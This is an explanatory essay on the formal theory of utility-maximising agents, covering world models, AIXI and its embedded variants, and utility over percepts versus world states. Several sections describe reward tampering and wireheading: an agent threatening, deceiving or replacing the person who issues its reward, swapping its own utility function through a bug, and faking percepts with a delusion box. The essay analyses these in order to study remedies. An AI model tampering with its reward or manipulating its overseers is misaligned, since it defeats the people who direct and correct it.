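# Utility-maximising agents: world models, utility over a lifespan, and utility functions that change

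## The parts of a utility-maximising agent

A utility-maximising agent is a theoretical model of a decision-maker that predicts the possible results of each available action, gives each result a number for how good it would be, and takes the action with the highest expected number. Economists apply the model to people and firms, philosophers use it to study what rational choice requires, and AI researchers treat it both as a design for machines and as an idealisation of how very capable machines might behave.

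A utility-maximising agent has two main parts: a world model, which gives probabilities for what will happen under each course of action, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. This follows a common view of human choice, that a person's beliefs and their desires or values completely determine what they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes this view as standard though contested. Lionel Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the two parts with a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with a friendly goal, the drone will leave the pizza in traffic if its map labels a highway as the delivery address.

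Most of the difficulties come from specifying the parts. A designer has to decide what the probabilities are about, whether utility depends on the agent's sensor readings or on the world behind them, and how to combine utilities from different moments of a long life. A physical agent raises a further problem because its values are stored in hardware, which an accident, a programmer or the agent itself might alter.

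### The cycle and its notation

Formal models divide time into steps. At each step, a robot that carries parcels around an office building, for example, gets a reading from its sensors and uses it to update its world model. A single reading usually leaves much uncertain. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that a view down a corridor may not show which corridor it is. A record of where the robot was a second ago will help. For each action open to it, the robot then predicts the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It scores each outcome, averages the scores weighted by probability, and takes the action with the highest average. The action changes something in the building, and the next step begins with a new reading.

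*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a notation for these parts that much of the later formal work shares. An action, *a*, is what the agent does at one time step. A percept, *e*, is what it receives from its surroundings at that step. A history, *h*, is the sequence of actions and percepts up to a given time, written *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂ and so on. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. The agent's belief, ρ, is the formal version of the world model, and gives the probability of each possible next percept for any history and action. A utility function, *u*, assigns a number to a history, though in other versions of the model it assigns numbers to states of the world or to whole futures. The expected utility of an action, *Q*, is the average of the utilities that could follow it,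 each weighted by its probability.

For an agent that acts only once, the calculation is a single sum over the possible percepts:

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ρ(e | h, a) × u(hae)

Here *hae* is the old history with the new action and percept added to the end. An agent with a future also has to count what comes later, so each term of the sum gains a second part:

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ρ(e | h, a) × [u(hae) + γ × V(hae)]

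*V* is the expected utility of carrying on from the new history under the policy π, and γ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later utility. Because of the added part, an agent cannot score its current action without predicting its own later actions. If nothing can tamper with the agent, π supplies that prediction.

A policy gives an action for every history, so it already includes the agent's responses to whatever it may learn. Everitt and colleagues point out that standard learning algorithms follow one policy the whole time, even though their response to a given situation changes with experience. The policy would change only if something replaced the rule that maps histories to actions.

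### One choice with numbers

Suppose the robot can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route has a 0.9 probability of delivering the parcel quickly, with utility 10, and a 0.1 probability of ending in a fall down the stairs, with utility 0. The slow route always delivers the parcel, but late, with utility 8. The fast route's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Since 9 exceeds 8, the robot takes the fast route. It will fall on about one trip in ten, when the slow route would have been better, but the choice was still right given the probabilities the robot had when it set off.

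Changing either the world model or the utility function can reverse the decision. If the world model put the chance of a clean run at 0.75, the fast route would score 7.5 and the robot would take the slow route. It would also take the slow route if that chance stayed at 0.9 but the utility function gave a late delivery 9.5. An observer who sees only which route the robot takes cannot tell which of these changes led to the choice.

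*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* has a fuller version, with different utilities, in which the robot also decides whether to wear protective pads. The route affects the probability of an accident, 0.2 on the short way and 0.01 on the long way. The pads leave that probability alone; they make an accident less severe and add some weight. The two decisions together give four combinations, and the robot scores each as a single option:

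| Route | Pads | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 83 |
| Short | No | 80.6 |
| Long | No | 79.2 |
| Long | Yes | 74.55 |

The robot should put on the pads and take the short way. A policy is also a combination of choices, but a far larger one, with a choice for every history the agent might encounter.

### Where the numbers come from

The agent needs to score outcomes, as with the 8 for a late parcel, because ranking them (quick delivery first, then late delivery, then the fall) isn't enough when it is uncertain. *Values*, a reference page on the theory of agents, gives the example of an agent that can leave the world as it is or take an action that might make things better or worse. To decide, the agent needs some measure of whether the possible gain is worth the possible loss, and a ranking doesn't provide one.

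The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which suitable numbers exist. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern came to the subject from economics: von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, trace their questions to attempts to describe exactly how an individual tries to obtain the most utility. The theorem concerns preferences between gambles, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Abram Demski, in an entry for the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI alignment, lists its four axioms. In plain words:

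- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does so after someone mixes the same third gamble into both, in the same proportion.

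If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Mathematicians do not dispute this result, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) reports a proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The usual proof also shows how to find the utilities. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, which starts from a slightly longer list of axioms, puts the best outcome at the top of the scale and the worst at the bottom. To place any other outcome, one finds the gamble between the best and the worst that the agent would accept as an even exchange for it. The robot's utility of 8 for a late delivery therefore means that it is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of a quick delivery and a 20 per cent chance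 of a fall. The robot prefers the fast route because it has a 90 per cent chance of success.

The top and bottom of the scale were free choices, so the theorem fixes utility only up to scale and zero point, and a utility of zero has no special meaning. Multiplying every utility by 5 and adding 20 turns 10, 8 and 0 into 70, 60 and 20. The fast route then scores 65 against 60, and the robot makes the same choice as before. Replacing the 8 with 9.5 also keeps the outcomes in the same order, but it changes the spacing between them, which changes the robot's choice. The theorem also gives no way to compare an 8 from one utility function with an 8 from another, which becomes a problem when a single agent has different functions at different times.

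People do not reliably satisfy the axioms. In the Allais paradox, which the same textbook describes, many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from both options, so the independence axiom requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of a million too. The theorem covers only agents that satisfy the axioms, and whether a rational agent must satisfy them is a separate question.

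### Reward and utility

In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from a feedback signal, each percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent receives the reward from outside, but computes utility itself from its history or its predictions. Everitt and colleagues treat reward maximisation as a special case of utility maximisation in which the utility function returns the latest reward.

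The well-known weakness of that special case is that the agent can manipulate whatever issues its reward. In a 2012 forum post, *Universal agents and utility functions*, Anja Heinisch imagines that a man called Bob issues the reward by pressing a button. A sufficiently clever agent will work out that it can threaten Bob, deceive him or replace him. If a box computes the reward instead, the agent might reprogram the box. Heinisch compares the reward to bars on a screen. The agent makes the bars as high as it can by any available means, and cannot connect them to any pattern in the world.

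Heinisch proposes replacing the reward with a utility function that refers to the patterns the designer cares about. Everitt and colleagues see a similar advantage, since a utility function can take the agent's own actions into account and so give a lower value to a score that the agent got by manipulating the signal. However, the designer has to describe the valuable patterns in advance, whereas a reward scheme lets Bob recognise them as they turn up. Heinisch concedes that this makes the problem strictly harder, and she calls the approach strictly safer for the same reasons. Calling it strictly safer in general seems too hasty to me, because a badly specified utility function can also make an agent behave badly, and much depends on what the function takes as its input.

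### The function and the calculator

An agent's utility calculator is the physical part that applies a utility function to predicted futures. When researchers write that an agent's utility function has changed, the physical change is that this calculator has started computing a different function. The original function is a mathematical object and cannot change. Similarly, a fault that makes a pocket calculator return 5 for 2 + 2 changes what the device computes without changing addition.

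Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility at each step equals its reward, which depends on making legal moves and on who wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command, instead of a move, that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. After the swap, the original function still gives every history the same value as before, but the agent no longer uses it to choose. To represent such cases, the paper's model splits each action into what the agent does to the world and which utility function it selects for the next step. An agent that does not modify its utility function selects the one it already has.

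An agent's utility function can change without the agent causing it. Heinisch mentions accidents and programmers who rewrite the relevant memory to correct a mistake, as well as wireheading, in which an agent secures high scores by tampering with the scoring. In all these cases the formula for expected utility becomes ambiguous, because its *u* could mean the function the calculator computes today or the one it will compute tomorrow. The formula needs a further rule for which function scores tomorrow's events.

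The separate calculator is an idealisation. According to *Values*, most things that one might consider agents have no genuine utility function, only some other representation of what they are trying to achieve. A person, for instance, may have no single part that we could identify as the calculator.

### AIXI

Much of the formal literature starts from AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, in effect a program that turns actions into percepts. A program's initial weight halves with every extra bit of length, which strongly favours simple environments. Hutter's review *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains how AIXI chooses an action. AIXI keeps the programs that agree with all percepts so far. For each action, it computes the weighted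 average of the total reward these programs predict up to the horizon (the last time step that counts), assuming the best available choice at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest average. AIXI thus maximises reward, and Heinisch's post was an attempt to give it a utility function instead. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it serves as an upper limit on performance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the result that no other agent achieves a higher expected total reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. This follows from AIXI's definition, since AIXI maximises exactly that average. AIXI is also a dualistic model, meaning that its actions affect the environment but never its own workings, and so nothing in the environment can rewrite the procedure by which it chooses. A physical agent's procedure can be rewritten because, as *Embedded Agency*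 (2019) stresses, the agent consists of parts that can be modified.

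## What the world model contains

*World model*, a reference page on agent foundations, points out that an agent typically could not hold a perfect copy of its world, so a useful definition of a world model has to allow for some error. World models also differ in what they assign probabilities to. Some predict the state of a building, for example, while others predict only the next camera image. This difference affects the agent's goals, because a designer can define utility over states of the building only if the model represents them.

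### Visible states

The simplest standard model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the world got there. A Markov decision process usually also includes a reward function and a discount factor. Without them it is a controlled Markov process, which is purely a world model.

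*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses the example of an agent in a row of five positions. The agent can move left or right, but a move sometimes fails and leaves it where it was. If a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.8, the agent has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of getting from the middle to the right-hand end in two moves. The agent sees its position directly, so its percept is the state of the world, and its model predicts that state.

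Such an agent needs little memory. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that in a known, fixed environment like this one, a policy can depend on the current state and the goal instead of the full history. The agent does need memory if the goal concerns the order of events. For example, a robot that has to visit the mail room and then the lobby must keep track of whether it has already been to the mail room.

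### Hidden states

A partially observed Markov decision process adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The model now represents the states of the world, which the agent cannot see, separately from the agent's observations of them. The agent assigns a probability to each state and revises these probabilities after every action and observation.

Suppose the parcel robot sets off from the lift towards the mail room. Its wheels slip on one trip in five, so before it looks, it gives a probability of 0.8 to being at the mail room and 0.2 to still being at the lift. The mail room has a red door, which the camera reports 90 per cent of the time when the robot is there. A red poster near the lift causes the same report 30 per cent of the time. The camera now reports a red door. Bayes' rule multiplies each earlier probability by the probability of the report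 in that place, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

| Location | Before the report | Chance of the report | Product | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail room | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Lift | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The products sum to 0.78, which is the probability that the model assigned to the report in advance. This is the ρ(e | h, a) in the formula for expected utility. If the camera had reported no red door, the products would have been 0.08 and 0.14, and the robot's probability of being at the mail room would have been only 0.36.

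In another example from Cifuentes, two states look identical, but the agent must take a different action in each to reach a third. An agent following a fixed rule based only on the latest observation repeats one action forever and never reaches the third state. An agent that chooses at random eventually reaches it, as would one that kept track of its past actions. Hidden states also allow an agent to achieve a goal without realising it, as when the robot is in the mail room but its camera has missed the door.

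### A mixture of programs

AIXI starts without any list of states. Its world model is the weighted average of its programs' predictions:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a)

Here ν is one hypothesis about the environment, *w* is its current weight, and ξ is the resulting prediction, which serves as AIXI's ρ. After each percept, AIXI multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a). This is the same calculation the robot made, with whole environments in place of locations. When the hypotheses are deterministic programs, a 20-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit program. It keeps that lead until it mispredicts a percept, when its weight falls to zero.

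The mixture predicts only percepts, and its hypotheses have no common component that represents the outside world. One program might produce the right camera images by simulating the building, so some of its internal data would correspond to the mail room. Another might produce the same images in a different way. If the two programs have equal length, AIXI gives them equal weight, because its formula ignores how they produce their output. A utility function about the parcel itself would therefore need a separate way to identify the parcel in each program, and some programs might contain nothing that corresponds to it.

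In exchange, AIXI gains generality. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) notes that models based on the full history include Markov decision processes as a special case. They can also represent worlds whose rules change over time. If the true environment is one of the hypotheses, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and they converge faster for simpler environments. This guarantee covers only the policy the agent actually follows, so an agent that never opens a certain door may keep wrong predictions about what is behind it.

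### Whether a capable agent must have a world model

Designers can build a world model into an agent, but an agent might also do well without a built-in one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action with no explicit representation of the world. Many later systems have learned to act without an explicit model, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that such systems must still learn a model if they are good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

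The theorem assumes a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and follows a deterministic policy that takes the history and a goal as inputs. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state at the next step, or to reach it eventually. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

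The agent must also meet a regret bound. For every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best policy for that goal. If δ = 0.1 and the best policy achieves a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time. The theorem does not require the agent to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Richens and colleagues recover the model by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. Suppose the robot's drive from the lift to the mail room succeeds with probability 0.8, and a tester who doesn't know this wants to estimate it. The tester sets a goal that the robot can meet in either of two ways over ten attempts, returning to the lift after each. It can press button A and then succeed at most *r* times, or press button B and then succeed more than *r* times. With *r* = 7, the chance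 of more than seven successes is 0.68, so a perfect agent presses B. With *r* = 8, the chance of more than eight successes is 0.38, so it presses A. The switch at 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8.

The tester needs only the first action that the policy gives for each goal, so the robot never has to make the ten attempts. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the regret bound limits by how much. The error in the estimate P̂ of a true probability P satisfies

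|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 for goals of depth 101 and 0.006 for goals of depth 10,001. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may fail at most of what it attempts, must have an accurate model if it meets that bound for deep enough goals. But for a rare event with a true probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent might have learned almost nothing about that event.

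Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the desired state at the next step, but not how likely each action is to do so. We therefore can't infer useful bounds on those probabilities from its policy.

Real agents are unlikely to meet a regret bound on every goal, so the researchers also tested the procedure on agents that broke it. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals. The recovered transition function still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, but an environment with 20 states is very small.

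Cifuentes extends the theorem to policies that choose at random, if δ is below one half. An agent allowed a larger δ could toss a coin between the two options every time, which would reveal nothing. The extension also covers partially observed environments, even those in which every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals concern the hidden states and set no time limit, so the agent needs to know the transition probabilities only for its first choice and can then do as well as possible by moving at random. If the goals concerned observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might also make the result false.

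How much an agent's policy reveals about the world also depends on its range of goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for a single reward function provides *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is here the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. The full transition function of such an environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, so an agent with one goal can be optimal while its policy leaves most of the transition function undetermined.

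The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns the information in a policy, and they state that it does not show whether the agent uses this information to plan. It also does not show that the agent has a separate utility calculator, because the tester supplies the goal and the policy only has to return suitable actions. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet the assumptions, and the tester could extract a world model from it, although no part of the table would predict or score outcomes. The theorem therefore supports only the world-model half of the usual division into a world model and a utility function, and only as a claim about the information in the policy, not about how the agent is built.

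The statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but derives a set of beliefs as well as a utility function from the agent's preferences. Those beliefs may be false, however. Richens and colleagues point out that one might fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random and has not had to learn anything about its environment.

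### Whether the model includes the agent

All three kinds of model take the agent's action as an input from outside, and predict what follows from it but not what caused it. *Embedded Agency* compares a dualistic agent of this kind to a person playing a video game. The player may be unsure which game it is, but doesn't need to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can affect it. An embedded agent is part of the world it is trying to predict and smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete and accurate model of it.

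AIXI cannot represent itself as part of its environment, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. Adding AIXI's policy to the hypotheses does not solve the problem, because the best policy may be different under the new mixture of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same problem for two agents that each try to predict the other. If one agent adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change to one that the other's hypotheses do not include. Avoiding this requires a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policies of the agents that use it.

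AIXI's formula also fixes how AIXI represents its own future. The formula assumes that AIXI will make the best choice at every later step, given everything that has happened by then. In every future it considers, AIXI therefore has a perfect memory, the same way of choosing and the same goal.

Suppose a magnet in one room would erase part of the parcel robot's memory. A robot built on AIXI's formula could learn to predict that visiting the room would distort its camera images or stop its motors from responding, because these are changes in its percepts and in the effects of its actions. It could not represent the loss of memory, so it might plan to pass the magnet and then open a door with a code it had learned the day before, since the formula assumes that it will still have the code. For the same reason, it could not foresee that visiting the room might change its goal.

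*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) describes some assumptions of AIXI's framework as unrealistic, including that the agent has perfect memory and cannot modify itself. Leaving out damage from the environment also matters by the agent's own standard. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that a damaged agent will be less able to maximise its utility.

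### Self-AIXI

One way to include an agent in its own world model is to have it predict its own actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues propose such an agent, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). In addition to its mixture over environments, Self-AIXI has a mixture, ζ, over the policies it might be following. It updates the weights on these policies by Bayes' rule, using its past actions as evidence.

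Self-AIXI computes the expected reward of each possible action, assuming that ζ will govern all its later actions, and takes the action with the highest. It searches for the best action only at the current step. It then updates ζ on the action it took, so its predictions of its own behaviour gradually reflect these small improvements.

A simple choice shows how Self-AIXI differs from AIXI. The left door leads to a junction where one turn earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The right door earns 0.7 for certain. AIXI assumes that it will take the better turn, so it values the left door at 1 and goes left. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives the better turn a probability of only 0.6, Self-AIXI values the left door at 0.6 and goes right, even though it would have taken the better turn at the junction.

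Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two main conditions. First, the policies in ζ must include Self-AIXI's own policy. Second, the shortfall that the self-model predicts after actions the agent does not take must not be much larger than its shortfall along the path the agent does take, which rules out getting stuck behind the right-hand door forever. They conjecture that the second condition holds except in some exotic cases. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

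Self-AIXI predicts its own future choices from experience, whereas AIXI assumes they will be perfect. Self-AIXI is still not part of the environment it models. Its beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the world, so it cannot represent an event in the world that changes how it chooses.

### Embedded versions of AIXI

A more direct approach is to let the same programs predict both percepts and actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

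*Embedded Agency* describes a problem for agents that predict their own actions. If an agent is certain that it will not take an action, the probability of any result given that action is 0/0, which is undefined. Joint AIXI avoids this because its mixture gives every possible action some positive probability. However, it also treats its own actions as evidence about the environment, so programs gain or lose weight depending on how well they predicted those actions, even if they predicted every percept correctly.

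Wyeth and Hutter show that this can prevent joint AIXI from learning a very simple environment, in which each percept copies the action before it. For a certain uncomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture assigns the correct sequence of percepts a probability that falls to zero. The ordinary AIXI mixture avoids this problem because its programs take actions as inputs and predict only percepts.

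This result assumes that an adversary selects the actions. Wyeth and Hutter make that assumption because joint AIXI's choices come from a process outside its own hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence of actions itself. The probabilities in the mixture can sum to less than 1 because some programs stop predicting. Wyeth and Hutter find that rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 partly solves the problem, because the mixture then learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether anything similar holds for stochastic environments is an open question.

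Reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed in 2015, removes the mismatch in computational power between the agent and the environments it considers, and lets those environments contain agents like itself. The programs it uses as hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Reflective oracles can also give Self-AIXI a set of policies that includes its own. Wyeth and Hutter credit the proof of this to a companion paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

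Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach, partly because an algorithm can approximate it more and more closely by running longer. Its main weakness is that it assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve its own reasoning.

Meulemans and colleagues give their agent hypotheses about whole universes. Each hypothesis describes both the agent, including how it learns, and its surroundings. The agent can then use its own choices to predict those of similar agents. In a game between two identical copies, for example, it can treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that the other copy will cooperate too. A dualistic agent treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own and defects, although both copies would do better if they cooperated.

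Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 model, space-time embedded intelligence, went furthest in placing the agent inside its environment. In the model's most extreme form, the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the environment. The machine can alter those bits like any others, so damage to the agent's memory or goals is an ordinary event within the model. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

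## Utility over observations and utility over the world

A utility function can score the agent's actions, its percepts, the states of the environment or the agent's own internal states, such as the contents of its memory. The parcel robot could have a utility function over any of the four:

| What the function scores | Example for the parcel robot | An easy way to a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | One point each time it opens its tray | Open and close the tray all day |
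| Percepts | One point for each camera image of the mail room's red door | Hang a photograph of the door in front of the camera |
| Environment states | One point for each parcel in the mail room | Carry parcels to the mail room |
| Internal states | One point for each delivery recorded in its memory | Write false records |

A utility function can also combine several inputs. Someone who tries to do as much good as possible but refuses to lie cares about both the state of the world and their own actions.

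Hanging up the photograph and writing false records would both count as wireheading, but the two robots have different aims. One scores camera images, so it has no particular reason to touch its memory. The other scores records, which it can edit directly without touching its camera.

An agent's behaviour often does not reveal whether its utility function is over observations or over the world. Suppose a woman refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality because the friends she met there would not be real. Her utility function seems to be over the world. But everything she knows about the world reaches her through her senses, so a function over percepts would also make her refuse if it gave a very low value to the experience of putting on the headset. That function is more complicated because it needs a special exception for the headset, which is a reason to think it is the wrong one. Simplicity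 doesn't help to decide between the two for a thermostat, because each temperature reading corresponds to exactly one internal state, and a function over either is equally simple.

The parcel robot will also deliver parcels under either a percept-based or a world-based utility function until it learns that it can control what its camera records.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical device, the delusion box, that lets an agent control its own percepts. The box sits between the environment and the agent. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary action, which affects the environment, and a program for the box to run. The environment produces a percept, the box applies the program to it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program passes every percept through unchanged, but the agent can replace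 it with any other program and so give itself any percepts it likes. The box changes only the agent's inputs, not the agent's internal workings, so even a dualistic model like AIXI can represent it.

Ring and Orseau consider four agents, all based on AIXI, that differ only in their utility functions and in the weight they give to future steps. None of the agents knows about the box at the start, but Ring and Orseau assume that each has explored enough to assign a high probability, P, to its existence.

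The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is its latest reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It programs the box to replace every reward with 1. Using the box is then worth at least P per step, because the agent gets the full reward if the box exists. Suppose that without using the box the agent expects an average reward of r̄ in a world that contains one. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if we generously assume perfect rewards in a world without a box. Comparing the two, the agent will use the box at the latest when

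P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold is two thirds for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5, and about 0.91 for one that expects 0.9.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its percepts show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose reaching the goal by ordinary means takes six steps, but three faked percepts from the box would also satisfy the utility function. Faking is then worth eight times as much if it works, so the agent uses the box if it thinks the probability of the box working is more than one eighth.

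The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for every percept it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to produce a simple repeating sequence that it can predict without error. Both this agent and the goal-seeking agent have to replace their percepts of the world with invented ones. The reinforcement-learning agent can change only the reward, and so can still observe its environment.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, so its utility is −ρ(h) at a fixed distance in the future, where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments consistent with the history *h*. When the agent writes its own percepts, they cannot rule out any environment that contains a delusion box, because every such environment would have produced them. Suppose the environments with a box have a combined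 weight of 0.01 and the true environment has a weight of 0.000001. If the agent always uses the box, the remaining weight can never fall below 0.01. If it observes the real environment, the weight can fall towards 0.000001, which gives it higher utility.

Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than full theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect that a version that has to learn the environment will behave similarly. Even for the version that knows the environment, they conclude only that it will not use the box consistently.

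### Utility computed from a learned model

A knowledge-seeking agent has no interest in delivering parcels, so a designer needs a remedy that also works for ordinary goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) draws one from introspection. Hibbard cannot see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on a mental model of them built from past observations, and he would avoid any delusion that made the model less accurate.

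Hibbard's agent first infers a model of the environment from its history, including its own actions, and then computes utility from the states of that model.

For the first step, AIXI would keep a mixture of deterministic programs. Hibbard's agent instead picks a single program, *q*, which may involve chance. It chooses the program with the highest value of

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

where P(h | q) is the probability that the program gives to the history and |q| is its length in bits. Suppose the percepts so far are 1, 0 and 1. A program that outputs 1 with a probability of 0.8 gives them a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a fair coin gives them 0.125. If the fair-coin program is one bit shorter, the agent prefers it, because an extra bit halves a program's score. After 100 percepts of which 80 are 1s, the 0.8 program fits better by a factor of more than 200 million, so a few extra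 bits no longer matter.

In the second step, the agent considers each sequence of internal states, *z*, that the model could have gone through, and averages their utilities:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

In the earlier example, the parcel robot assigned a probability of 0.92 to being at the mail room after its camera reported a red door. If being at the mail room has a utility of 1 and being at the lift has a utility of 0, the robot's history has a utility of 0.92. The robot could not raise this utility by hanging a photograph of a red door in front of the camera, because its model includes that action and so predicts a report of a red door wherever the robot is. The report would then be no evidence of location, and the probability would stay at 0.8, its value before the report.

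The designer cannot write the utility function in terms of the model's variables, because the agent has not learned them yet. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and including an algorithm that finds the matching part of the model once it exists. During a training period, the agent follows a different utility function that makes it learn about its environment, and then it switches to its mature one.

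In one of Hibbard's simple examples, we can picture the main variable as a lamp. Every four steps, the lamp is randomly set to on or off, and it stays that way until the next draw. The agent sees the lamp unless it activates a delusion box, in which case it sees whatever it chooses. At each step, the agent guesses whether the lamp will be on or off at the next step, and gets a utility of 1 if it is right.

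The agent first has to learn that the lamp is distinct from its own percepts, which it can do by turning on the box for a step or two between draws. When it looks again, the lamp always has the same setting as before. Something other than the percept must have stored that setting, so an accurate model needs a variable for it, and the utility function's specification matches this variable.

An agent that watches the lamp guesses correctly on three steps out of four and is right half the time on the fourth, just after a new draw. Its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. An agent that keeps the box on has to guess blindly and averages 0.5, so watching gives higher utility. If the utility function had compared the guess with the percept, the agent could have programmed the box to agree with every guess and scored 1.

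These figures compare constant watching with constant delusion, but the agent needs only one look in each cycle, just after the draw, and could leave the box on for the other three steps without losing any utility. Hibbard proves that the agent in his longer example will leave the box off. Its utility depends on a variable that it never sees and has to infer from two others. At every step, there is a 1 per cent chance that the usual pattern breaks, so old information gradually becomes unreliable. Hibbard sees no conflict with Ring and Orseau's results, because they concern utility functions that depend only on percepts. His functions also depend on actions, so the agent can take into account that using the box would leave it less well informed.

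In both examples, the agent's actions don't affect the environment and its utility depends on guessing correctly, so accurate information raises its utility directly. Most goals don't reward accurate information in this way. Before the robot looks for the red door, its expected utility is 0.8, the probability that it is at the mail room. Looking gives a 0.78 chance of a report that raises this to 0.92 and a 0.22 chance of one that lowers it to 0.36, which still averages 0.8. The robot benefits from looking only because it can act on what it learns, by driving on if it sees no red door. Hibbard's remedy removes the reward for faking percepts in this case too, but how much the agent would give up to keep its observations accurate depends on what it can do with the information.

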